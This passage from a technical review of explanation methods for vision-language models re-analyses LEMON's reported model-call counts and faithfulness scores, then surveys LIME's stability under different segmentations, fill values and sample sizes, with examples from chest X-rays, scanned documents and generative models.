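| CLIP | DIME | 1.279 | 0.920 | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.757 | 0.716 | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.099 | 0.679 | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | LIME | 0.309 image, 0.322 text | 0.706 image, 0.920 text | 3,447 | 98.5 |
| LXMERT | SHAP | 0.305 image, 0.445 text | 0.155 image, 0.726 text | 1,798 | 24.0 |
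| LXMERT | DIME | 1.412 | 0.554 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.991 | 0.688 | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.373 | 0.602 | 5,126 | 20.6 |

LEMON was the fastest method on both models, and its AOPC was 86% of DIME's on CLIP and 97% on LXMERT. Its explanations had about 20 units on average, fewer than DIME's (22 on CLIP and 29 on LXMERT) and MM-SHAP's (25 to 26 on both).

The abstract reports that LEMON needs 35 to 67 times fewer model evaluations and runs 2 to 8 times faster than strong multimodal baselines. The 2 to 8 times speedup holds only against DIME. LEMON was 1.3 times faster than MM-SHAP on CLIP and 1.5 times faster on LXMERT, although its published pass counts are 35 and 20 times lower.

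### The pass counts are probably running totals

LIME's pass count is 94 times higher for CLIP than for LXMERT, yet LIME took half as long to explain CLIP. Qin and colleagues also write that all methods had matched query budgets, which is hard to reconcile with the 67-fold difference in pass counts between DIME and LEMON.

The published standard deviations suggest that the software never resets its count of model calls between examples. If each explanation takes c calls, the recorded counts over 200 examples are c, 2c, 3c and so on up to 200c, with a mean of 100.5c and a standard deviation of 57.7c. With c = 27, these come to 2,714 and 1,559, exactly the figures published for LEMON on CLIP. With c = 51, they come to 5,126 and 2,944, exactly the figures for LEMON on LXMERT. All but one of the published average explanation lengths are multiples of 1/200, which also fits a sample of 200 examples.

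| Model | Method | Published average | Published standard deviation | Calls per explanation, if a running total | Standard deviation, if a running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | LIME | 323,634 | 185,930 | 3,220 | 185,900 |
| CLIP | DIME | 180,857 | 103,489 | 1,800 | 103,900 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 96,030 | 55,043 | 956 | 55,200 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 2,714 | 1,559 | 27 | 1,559 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 263,610 | 151,440 | 2,623 | 151,400 |
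| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 103,622 | 59,532 | 1,031 | 59,500 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 5,126 | 2,944 | 51 | 2,944 |

The counts for LIME and SHAP on LXMERT hardly vary between examples, so they appear to be ordinary counts per explanation. With the correction, LIME takes about 3,220 calls on CLIP and 3,447 on LXMERT, so the 94-fold difference disappears. SHAP's count for CLIP does not fit the formula, but it would if the counter had started well above zero.

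A call can also contain more than one input. LEMON ran 800 masks in 27 calls, close to the 25 batches that 800 masks make at 32 per batch, the batch size given for LXMERT. MM-SHAP's calls probably contained one input each, because each call took about as long as LEMON's average time per mask. On CLIP, the times were about 10 milliseconds per MM-SHAP call and about 9 per LEMON mask. On LXMERT, they were 30 and 26 milliseconds.

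If this is right, LEMON ran about 800 masked inputs per explanation and MM-SHAP about 1,000, which would explain why their running times are similar. The claimed 20- to 35-fold reduction would then come mostly from comparing a number of batches with a number of single inputs. If each of DIME's 1,800 calls on CLIP paired one masked input with 100 swapped-in examples, those calls could still contain about 180,000 passes.

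The comparison with MM-SHAP also depends on how many masks MM-SHAP uses. Parcalabescu and Frank used only about 81 for a typical MS COCO caption and its image patches, which took about three seconds for CLIP on an older graphics card, an NVIDIA Titan X. On the hardware that Qin and colleagues used, 81 masks at 10 milliseconds each would take less than a second, compared with 7.5 seconds for LEMON, but explanations from so few masks would be noisier.

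Qin and colleagues did not test a gradient method. LEMON took more than 400 times as long as the 0.0165 seconds per image that Zhao and colleagues reported for Grad-ECLIP, though on different hardware. Grad-ECLIP's image and word scores are not on one scale, so they can't be ranked together for a joint deletion test. Integrated gradients would be a better comparison because, when computed over the word embeddings and image features together, they put both modalities on one scale. With 50 steps, they would need 50 forward and backward passes instead of LEMON's 800 forward passes.

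### AOPC varies widely on CLIP

On CLIP, the standard deviation of the AOPC is 2.838 for LEMON and 2.859 for DIME, each more than twice the average. With 200 examples, the standard error of LEMON's average is about 0.20, while its gap to DIME is 0.18, so the data don't establish that DIME is more faithful than LEMON on CLIP. Nor do they establish that LEMON is more faithful than MM-SHAP. Testing the per-example differences could be more decisive, since all the methods explained the same model. On LXMERT, the scores vary less. LEMON and DIME are again too close to separate, but LEMON's lead of 0.38 over MM-SHAP is more than eight standard errors.

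A large spread around a small average also means that many scores are low. If LEMON's scores on CLIP follow a bell curve, about a third are negative. A negative score means that removing the units LEMON ranked highest raised CLIP's score on average.

Single-modality scores are not comparable with joint ones. Suppose a question has five words that each contribute 0.2 to the output, and the picture has 15 superpixels that contribute nothing. Deleting only the words, one at a time, lowers the output by a total of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, an average of 0.6. A perfect joint ranking puts the same words first and the superpixels after them, so the drop stays at 1.0 for 15 more steps and the average is 0.9, even though both explanations rank the words equally well.

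A text-only test also leaves the picture intact, while a joint test ends with both the words and the picture hidden. SHAP's AOPC of 4.118 for text on CLIP therefore doesn't mean that it was more faithful than LEMON. SHAP's AOPC for images was 0.140, which suggests that hiding words changed CLIP's score much more than hiding parts of the picture. LIME's gap is much smaller (2.795 for text and 2.046 for images), so part of SHAP's gap probably comes from ranking the superpixels poorly.

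Comparing AOPC between CLIP and LXMERT is also misleading. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the highest possible AOPC depends on the model. Consider two models whose output falls from 1 to 0 when a region and a word are both hidden. The first model needs both, so hiding either one lowers the output to 0, and the AOPC is 1. The second needs only one of them, so its output stays at 1 until both are hidden, and the AOPC is 0.5 even for a perfect explanation. Among text classifiers tested on the same dataset, the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

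Edin and colleagues therefore find the lowest and highest possible AOPC for each input and rescale the score so that these become 0 and 1. Trying every removal order is infeasible beyond about a dozen units, so they use a beam search, which keeps only the few best partial orders at each step. For one input with 65 units, this would take about 21,000 model runs with a beam of five. Rescaling can't change which method did best on a single input, but it can change the averages, because inputs with a wide range of possible scores no longer dominate them.

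### Stability of image and text explanations

On LXMERT, both LIME and SHAP were less stable for images than for text. SHAP's rank correlation was 0.155 for images, so two runs on the same picture gave almost unrelated rankings. On CLIP, SHAP was again less stable for images, but LIME was slightly more stable for images (0.985) than for text (0.953).

One likely reason for the instability of image explanations is the number of units. If each unit is hidden half the time and all N masks have equal weight, the random error of a LIME coefficient is about

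2s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the surrogate can't fit. With s = 0.2 and 800 masks, the error is 0.014. If five words share a total effect of 1, their coefficients average 0.2, so the error is about 7% of a typical coefficient. If 60 superpixels share the same effect, their coefficients average 0.017 and the error is about 85% of that. The ranking of the words will then be much more stable than the ranking of the superpixels.

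LIME's image stability may have been higher on CLIP than on LXMERT because LXMERT's object detector runs again on every altered photograph. An object can suddenly disappear from the detector's list or change position, which increases the part of the output that a linear surrogate can't fit. A test with the 36 detected objects as units would show how much of the instability comes from the detector. The number of units can't explain the difference. If the corrected counts are right, the number of masks can't either, since LIME used about as many calls on both models.

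SHAP also gave nonzero scores to more units, an average of 58 per explanation on CLIP and 71 on LXMERT, counting both modalities, compared with 19 and 25 for LIME. Many of SHAP's scores are probably close together, so small random errors reorder them. A rank correlation gives swaps at the bottom of the list as much weight as swaps at the top.

Among the joint methods, LEMON was the least stable on CLIP, at 0.679 compared with 0.920 for DIME and 0.716 for MM-SHAP. On LXMERT, it was slightly more stable than DIME but less stable than MM-SHAP. Qin and colleagues attribute LEMON's instability to the random masks and the lasso. When two units have similar effects on the output, the lasso may keep one in one run and the other in the next.

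They suggest using more masks and combining several runs, for instance by taking each unit's median coefficient. This would remove much of LEMON's speed advantage. Eight runs on CLIP would take about 60 seconds, as long as one DIME explanation, and two runs on LXMERT would take about 41 seconds, also close to DIME's time.

### Chest X-rays with radiologists' markings

Qin and colleagues also applied LEMON to CaMCheX, a chest X-ray classifier with three modalities. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, 2025) introduced the model, which combines X-rays, the referring clinician's written reason for the examination, and vital signs such as temperature and heart rate. Convolutional networks process the X-rays, a medical language model processes the text and vital signs, and a Transformer combines the results. In the LEMON test, the model received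 the frontal X-ray but not the side view.

Qin and colleagues compared the explanations with REFLACX, a dataset that Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues collected from five radiologists (*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, 2022). The radiologists drew ellipses around abnormalities and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. Qin and colleagues kept findings that CaMCheX predicted with probability at least 0.7 and that a radiologist had marked with certainty at least 4. This left 24 cases: 11 of an enlarged heart, five of partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), five of fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and three of fluid in the lungs (oedema).

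LEMON's modality shares follow MM-SHAP's formula, with the surrogate's coefficients in place of Shapley values. The last two columns are based on the eight superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. They give the median share of the ellipse that these superpixels covered and the median share of their weight that fell inside the ellipse.

| Finding | Cases | Image share | Text share | Vital signs share | Ellipse covered | Weight inside ellipse |
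|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 97% | 41% |
| Enlarged heart | 11 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 90% | 43% |
| Atelectasis | 5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 100% | 24% |
| Pleural effusion | 5 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 100% | 63% |

The superpixels covered almost all of the marked areas but also extended far beyond them. In 23 of the 24 cases, at least one of the eight superpixels had a tenth or more of its area inside the ellipse, but this criterion is easy to meet.

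A stricter test compared the heat inside each ellipse with the heat outside it, then repeated the comparison after shifting the ellipse to random positions. The median result was 2.3 standard deviations above the average for shifted ellipses. This baseline is still weak. The heart is in roughly the same place in every X-ray, so a map that always highlighted the heart would also beat randomly shifted ellipses. In the REFLACX data, radiologists' gaze on an X-ray had a correlation of 0.380 with the ellipses for that X-ray, and a fixed map of their average gaze over all X-rays, adjusted for the position of the chest, reached 0.326.

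Radiologists also disagreed about where to draw the ellipses. When several marked the same X-ray, the overlap between two ellipses (intersection over union) averaged 0.75 for an enlarged heart, but only 0.29 to 0.37 for atelectasis. LEMON's low score for atelectasis may partly reflect this disagreement. REFLACX also took about 80% of its X-rays from outside the test set of MIMIC-CXR, the collection on which Sloan and colleagues trained CaMCheX, so many of the 24 X-rays may have been in the model's training data.

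The modality shares fall in the same order as the accuracy of each modality alone. Sloan and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 0.346 for a single X-ray, 0.268 for the clinician's text and 0.128 for the vital signs. This metric is higher when a model ranks true findings above false ones. The agreement is only a rough check, since a model can rely heavily on an input that is a poor guide to the diagnosis. The image share of 0.68 is probably too high for CaMCheX's predictions in general, because the selected cases favour the image: each had an abnormality that a radiologist could see and mark with confidence.

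The breakdown by finding omits the three oedema cases because there were so few, but the other rows imply that their image share was only about a quarter and their text share about two thirds. In the one example shown, CaMCheX predicted oedema with a probability of 0.977. The clinician's text already contained the word "edema", which had a coefficient of 29.66. No other word had a coefficient above 0.18, and the vital signs shown had coefficients of 0.00. This suggests that the model relied on a suspicion in the referral instead of detecting the fluid in the X-ray. Deleting the word and running CaMCheX again would test this directly.

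A gradient comparison would have been easy here too, because Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks like those in CaMCheX. The closest available results are for a different classifier. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2023) compared three kinds of heat map, including Grad-CAM, with the REFLACX ellipses. For a network trained without location labels, the activations of the last spatial layer gave the best maps on validation data, ahead of Grad-CAM. On the 506 test images, the overlap between these activation maps and the ellipses averaged 0.386 for an enlarged heart and 0.245 for atelectasis. LEMON's medians were 0.270 and 0.128, but the lower values don't show that LEMON is worse, because the classifiers and images differ. The earlier study also chose the best heat-map threshold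 for each finding, whereas Qin and colleagues averaged over a fixed range.

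## How stable LIME is on text, photographs and documents

Two LIME explanations of the same prediction can differ for three reasons. LIME draws its masks at random, so a second run uses different masks. The two runs may also segment the input into different units, or use different fill values to replace hidden units. Only random sampling makes runs with identical settings differ, and using more masks reduces only this effect.

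### Sampling noise and the number of units

The random error of a LIME coefficient is about 2s/√N for N equally weighted masks, where s measures the variation that the surrogate can't fit, so halving the error takes four times as many masks. If d units share a total effect of 1 equally, the error relative to each unit's coefficient is

2sd / √N

To keep this relative error constant, N has to grow with the square of d. With s = 0.2, a relative error of 10% requires:

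| Units | Masks |
|---|---|
| 5 words | 400 |
| 16 grid cells | 4,096 |
| 60 superpixels | 57,600 |
| 300 superpixels | 1,440,000 |

Real explanations are usually easier to estimate, because a few units have most of the effect. If one of the 60 superpixels has a coefficient of 0.5, its relative error is only 2.5% with 1,000 masks. The top of the ranking can therefore be stable while the rest is mostly noise. *S-LIME* (2021) found this pattern in tabular data about breast cancer. Over 100 runs with 1,000 samples each, only three features consistently appeared in LIME's list of five.

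The kernel can make the noise much worse. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each, keeping the superpixels the same. Even with more than 2,000 masks, the lists of the top 20 superpixels from different seeds had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4, so two lists shared roughly 11 of the 20.

Tan and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the tiny weights given to the masks. They used Euclidean distance with the default kernel width of 0.25, so a mask that hides k superpixels has a weight of exp(−16k), or about 10⁻⁷ for one superpixel and 10⁻⁷⁰ for ten. Nearly every mask then has almost no effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls all the coefficients towards zero. LIME's default image code avoids this by using cosine distance, where a mask that hides half the superpixels still has a weight of about 0.50. The low agreement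 therefore results from one setting and doesn't apply to LIME in general.

The proposed remedy builds the weights into the sampling, so that lightly masked images come up more often and all masks count equally. With 1,024 masks and a width of 0.25, this raised the Jaccard index to 0.998. But according to the published formula, each superpixel then stays visible with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶), or about 0.9999999. For an image with 60 superpixels, the chance that at least one of the 1,024 masks hides anything is below 1%. Ten runs on unaltered copies of a photograph would agree perfectly, but they would not show which superpixels matter. The paper also reports a better surrogate fit than LIME's, so the software may not follow the formula exactly. At a width of 1, where the masks hide about a quarter of the superpixels, the index was 0.725.

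### Long texts need more samples

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested how LIME's explanations of text classifiers vary with the number of samples. They used three classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and three collections of texts, and compared explanations made with 1,000 to 7,000 samples with one made with the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on the two collections of shorter texts, and 71.5% on film reviews from IMDB. For the film reviews, small changes in the number of samples had large effects when there were fewer than about 4,000 samples.

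Burger and colleagues also found diminishing returns from more samples, but part of this probably comes from the reference, which is itself a single random run. The noise in the difference between a run with N samples and the reference is proportional to

√(1/N + 1/5,000)

Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 reduces this by 47%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 59%. Comparing pairs of runs with the same number of samples would show more clearly how quickly LIME's explanations stabilize.

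Much longer texts need far more than 5,000 samples. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, explained a network that classifies cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With 5,000 samples, which is fewer than two per token for the longest reports, LIME's list of the 40 most important words changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, the researchers judged that about 50,000 samples were close to the minimum for repeatable explanations. They give no stability score, so this number is a practical estimate for these reports and this network.

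The extra samples raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. Dhaubhadel and colleagues therefore switched to multiplying the gradient by the input, which they say takes one to two seconds per report.

| Method | 1,000 reports | 13,000 reports, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 50,000 samples | about 80 hours | about 43 days |
| Gradient times input | 50 minutes | about 11 hours |

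The 50 minutes equal three seconds per report, slightly more than the stated time, but the gradient is still almost 100 times faster. The researchers write that the two methods gave similar explanations. They compared how often each word had a positive or negative weight in each method, which tests agreement, not faithfulness. The gradient method also requires a choice similar to a fill value. Before multiplying, the researchers subtract the average word embedding from each word's embedding, and subtracting a different embedding would give different scores.

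Captions and questions are much shorter than these reports, so in most image-text models the image is the main source of sampling noise. On VQA v2, for example, LIME's explanations of LXMERT were less stable for images than for questions. Scanned documents are an exception, because a page can contain hundreds of words.

### Dividing a document into units

Segmentation also affects masking methods other than LIME. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied how RISE samples masks, divides the image and calculates scores from the model's outputs. Segmentation significantly affected the results, while the score calculation had little effect.

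Documents are a hard case because they combine text, tables, lines and logos in one image. Superpixel algorithms may split a word across several units or merge it with the surrounding paper. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared two such algorithms with segmentations based on page layout. They explained the predictions of a ResNet-50 network trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. For the LIME tests, they chose invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

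The two superpixel algorithms were quickshift, LIME's default, and SLIC, which produces more compact superpixels. The alternatives to superpixels were regular grids and the boxes that optical character recognition (OCR) software draws around pieces of text. Some segmentations kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page into grid cells. Hidden units were filled with black.

The table gives the average rank correlation between repeated runs, the surrogate's R² (the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate explains), and the areas under the curves from the insertion and deletion tests.

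| Units | Stability | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
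| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

Stability fell steadily with finer grids around the text boxes, as the calculation above predicts. Quickshift, LIME's default superpixel method, was the least stable, and its insertion and deletion areas were almost equal. A random ranking gives equal areas on average, because its reverse is also random. Quickshift's rankings on these pages were therefore little better than chance.

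R² calls for more caution because it rose from 0.244 to 0.285 between the 10 × 10 and 30 × 10 grids, while stability and insertion got worse. Telnoff and colleagues fitted the surrogate without a penalty, and an unpenalized regression fits random variation more closely as it gains coefficients. This may also partly explain quickshift's R² of 0.389. Testing each surrogate on new masks would show whether it fits well or overfits.

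The text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores, but part of their lead may come from the test. If only text boxes are units, the rest of the page apparently stays visible, so even the fully masked page looks somewhat like a document. Adding the rest of the page as a single unit reduced the insertion area from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion area from 0.031 to 0.359. LIME may have ranked the units badly, or the test may work poorly when one unit covers most of the page. Using only text boxes also prevents LIME from assigning importance to a logo or the lines of a table.

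### Identification codes that superpixels obscure

Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes specific to their category, and networks can learn to classify a page by its code instead of its other content. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that this affects 25% to 50% of predictions, and that covering the codes lowers accuracy substantially.

Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages for this shortcut. With text boxes as units, LIME ranked the code first on 15 pages. With SLIC, the code was among the top five units on only five of those 15. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and the lowest was 71. They explain that SLIC often merges a small code with the paper around it, which dilutes the code's effect.

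They selected the 15 pages because the text boxes had found the code there, so the comparison favours text boxes. They don't report how many codes SLIC ranked first and the text boxes missed. Still, the codes are a known shortcut in this collection, and an analyst who looked only at the top five SLIC units would have missed the code on two thirds of these pages.

The network in this study received only the scanned image. A document classifier that also receives the recognised text gets each word twice, in the image and as text, as meme classifiers do. Text boxes would make it easy to hide both copies together.

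### The choice of fill value

Changing the fill value can change the explanation, even with fixed units and many masks. Tan and colleagues compared LIME's default mean colour with black, white, red, blue and yellow. With more than 2,000 masks, the most important superpixel was the same in fewer than 70% of comparisons. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, since LIME was also unstable elsewhere in their experiments.

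In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran LIME on ResNet-50 using eight different colours to fill the masked regions. The top-ranked units for different colours agreed little more than random selections would. One reason is that the masks themselves affect the prediction. Blacking out patches of ImageNet photographs shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the picture.

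A Vision Transformer can run without some of its image patches, so Jain and colleagues dropped the hidden patches from the input instead of choosing a fill value. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest then changed the Transformer's predictions faster than removing random patches. For ResNet-50, where the test used black patches, LIME's ranking did no better than a random one. Dropping patches should also work for CLIP's Vision Transformer versions, though not for its convolutional ones. It removes only the effect of the fill value, and new random masks would still change the explanation.

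Training can also help. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed, masking unimportant patches changed its predictions much less often. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a linear adjustment of the model's scores before the softmax, which takes less compute than retraining.

### Realistic fills

Inpainting models can also fill a hidden superpixel. They generate plausible content from the surrounding picture, so the masked images look more like the training data. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) compares plain LIME with two inpainting variants: LIME-G, which uses the older DeepFill model, and the paper's own method, LILI, which uses the newer LaMa. All three methods explain InceptionV3's predictions for ImageNet photographs.

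Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the internal features of altered and real images. A lower score means the altered images are more realistic. LILI scored 6.7, LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5. By this measure, the images DeepFill produced for LIME-G were less realistic than those with LIME's patches of mean colour.

As a proxy for faithfulness, they cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle that contained the highlighted superpixels, enlarged the crop and ran the network on it. The score is

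log(a) − log(p)

where a is the crop's share of the image, counted as at least 5%, and p is the probability of the original class. Lower is better, since a good explanation should find a small area that is enough for the prediction. To measure stability, they ran each method ten times on 100 photographs and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings.

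| Method | Crop score, average | Stability (Kendall's W) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | −1.637 to −1.744 | 0.723 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LILI | −1.692 to −1.816 | 0.852 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The ranges cover four settings for how far the fill extends beyond the edge of the superpixel. LILI's best score corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller than LIME's at the same probability. Judging by the published spread, this gap is less than two standard errors, and it comes from the best of four settings tried on the same 100 photographs. Comparing the methods image by image could be more decisive. The score also captures little about the order of the superpixels within the crop, which a deletion test would measure.

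LILI took almost three times as long as LIME and was slightly less stable. Lindl and colleagues suggest that it was less stable because its fill for one superpixel depends on which others are missing, whereas LIME's fill is always the same colour. With LILI, the same superpixel can therefore have different effects in different masks, which increases the variation that a linear surrogate can't fit. LIME's stability of 0.889 is far better than the results in the GLIME study would suggest. The two studies used different networks and measures, but Lindl and colleagues also kept LIME's default settings, including its distance.

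Inpainting can also restore what LIME has masked. In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips but left traces at their edges, and LaMa used the traces to paint the rose hips back in. Extending the fill by eight pixels removed the rose hips. For the question about the red bus, an inpainting model might complete a partly hidden bus in red. But fixed colours can fail too. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, none of eight simple fill rules made LIME rank the plaster first, whereas LILI did.

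### Masking only the relevant region

If the number of samples must grow with the square of the number of units, halving the units cuts the samples needed to a quarter. One way to reduce the number of units is to mask only part of the image. In *XAI-CLIP*, Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues (2026) used MediCLIP, a medical adaptation of CLIP, to locate organs in abdominal scans. They then explained MedSAM, a model that outlines organs, by applying masking methods only in the regions MediCLIP found. For LIME, this left about 150 superpixels in a 512 × 512 image, and they used 200 to 500 samples.

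The paper reports up to 60% less running time, but this refers to occlusion. LIME gained less.

| Method | Apple M1 Max, seconds | NVIDIA RTX 4070, seconds | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 401 → 151 | 309 → 94 | 62% and 69% |
| LIME | 420 → 311 | 284 → 224 | 26% and 21% |

Alzubaidi and colleagues did not measure how well repeated runs agree. With 150 superpixels, 200 samples provide barely more data points than coefficients to fit, so the lower part of the ranking is probably unstable. The method would need far fewer superpixels for a few hundred samples to be enough.

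They also report that LIME's maps overlapped better with the organs. The Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, rose from below 0.1 in many cases to an average of 0.412. This increase would be expected even if the explanations were no more faithful, because LIME could now highlight only superpixels in the selected regions. The guided explanations could not show whether MedSAM relied on anything elsewhere in the scan. The paper's RISE maps suggest that this is a real concern, because they gave the lowest importance to the organs and more to the surrounding tissue.

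The guidance also depends on MediCLIP finding the right region. Its Dice score was 0.64 for the liver but only 0.24 for the spleen and 0.16 for the pancreas. Running LIME first on a few large units that cover the whole image, then dividing only the important ones, would avoid relying on a second model. It could still miss a small detail, such as an identification code, whose effect disappears in a large unit.

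### Repeatable explanations can be wrong

Most gradient methods have no sampling noise, but their maps can still change sharply when the input changes slightly. On CLIP, sensitivity to such changes varied more than fivefold between methods.

For example, suppose the output is the larger of two numbers, 0.50 from an image region and 0.49 from a word. The gradient times the input gives the region 0.50 and the word 0. If a tiny change raises the word's number to 0.51, the scores become 0 and 0.51, although the output rises by only 0.01. LIME with all four masks and equal weights gives 0.255 and 0.245 before the change, and 0.25 and 0.26 after it. The order still changes, but each score moves by at most 0.015. LIME is not always this steady, because a slight change to a photograph can also move the borders of its superpixels.

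Retraining the model is another test of repeatability. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking to explain networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Maps from ten retrained versions of the same network were usually similar, but maps from different kinds of network agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted about equally well. The similarity within one kind of network is less surprising because the researchers retrained only the last few layers. The disagreement between kinds of network isn't necessarily a fault of the explanations, since different networks may rely on different parts of an image.

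Fixing LIME's random seed makes its explanations repeatable, but it hides the sampling error because every run repeats the same error. Some variants replace random samples with existing training examples. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that one such method is stable but may approximate the model badly where there are few training examples. On the scanned documents, the cells of the 4 × 4 grid were the most stable units, but the text boxes did better on both insertion and deletion.

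More masks don't solve the problem either. With the mean-colour fill, adding masks brings the coefficient of a uniformly red side of a bus closer to zero, so LIME rates the side of the bus as unimportant more consistently across repeated runs.

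## A benchmark of explanations for generative vision-language models

Many vision-language models now write an answer instead of choosing one from a fixed list. Models such as LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL turn the image into a sequence of visual tokens and pass them, joined to the question's tokens, to a language model, which writes the answer one token at a time. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) compares eight explanation methods on these three model families. It also proposes a new test of faithfulness, because tests of one modality at a time can fail when the question and the image supply the same evidence.

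The inputs are also much longer than a CLIP caption and its patches. Ky and colleagues estimate that a typical image and question take about 2,000 tokens. If 2,000 units shared an effect equally, LIME would need about 64 million masks to estimate each share to within 10%, assuming the same unexplained variation (s = 0.2) as in the superpixel calculation. Masking methods therefore group the visual tokens into larger regions.

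### Scoring a written answer

LIME and gradient methods both need a single number to explain. For a written answer, this is usually the likelihood of the original answer. The researcher masks the input, feeds the original answer back into the model, and reads off the probability of each of its tokens. This takes one forward pass however long the answer is, because the model doesn't have to write anything. Ky and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

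f(I, T) = exp(Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | I, T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

where I is the image, T is the question and yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer.

Others average the probabilities or their logarithms, and the choice affects the explanation. Suppose a model answers "a red bus" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three words, and hiding the side of the bus lowers the probability of "red" to 0.1 without changing the other two. The product falls by 80%, from 0.36 to 0.07, but the average probability falls by only 18%, from 0.73 to 0.60.

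Many tokens barely depend on the image. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture. It answered Leonardo da Vinci, but with a fully blurred copy it answered Vincent van Gogh. They then scored the original answer with the blurred picture. Words such as "was" and "by" kept almost the same probability, and so did the later parts of the painter's name, because the preceding text already made them likely. Xing and colleagues therefore explain only the tokens for which

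log P(token | image, preceding text) − log P(token | blurred image, preceding text)

exceeds a threshold. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about pictures that CLIP fails to tell apart, this improved the insertion score from 0.784 to 0.811 and the deletion score from 0.403 to 0.366, compared with scoring the whole answer. On two other datasets the results were mixed.

Ky and colleagues left out proprietary models because commercial interfaces may hide these probabilities. In *SPEX*, however, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) used a masking method to explain reasoning errors by GPT-4o mini, a closed model. They also mention measuring the similarity between the new text and the original as a substitute for likelihood. For a yes-or-no question, one could record each answer as 1 or 0. These values have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with 1,000 equally weighted masks the random error of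 a LIME coefficient would be at most about 0.03.

### When the text is enough

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that researchers should stop using single-modality explanations for multimodal models. In the main example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical report. The model relies on the phrase "common cold" and ignores the X-ray, but separate explanations highlight the lungs and the symptoms in the report, which wrongly suggests that it combined the two.

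This objection is fair against heat maps that software rescales for each picture, but weaker against masking. If a model ignores the X-ray, hiding parts of it does not change its output, so LIME's image coefficients are all near zero, and a display that keeps the original scale would show this. But the coefficients can also be near zero because the text supplies the same evidence as the image, as in the question about the colour of the red bus.

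Ky and colleagues show that redundancy of this kind also invalidates the deletion and insertion tests. If either modality alone gives the model full confidence and the question stays intact, the output is 1 however much of the image the test removes or restores, so the area under both curves is 1. Every ranking of the image regions, correct or random, therefore gets the worst possible deletion score and the best possible insertion score.

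Their illustration is the question "Is there a tennis racket?" Removing the area inside a human-drawn box around the racket barely changed the model's confidence. Ky and colleagues treat the box as a perfect explanation, but a flat curve is also what one would expect from a model that never used the racket. Four runs of the model can separate the possibilities:

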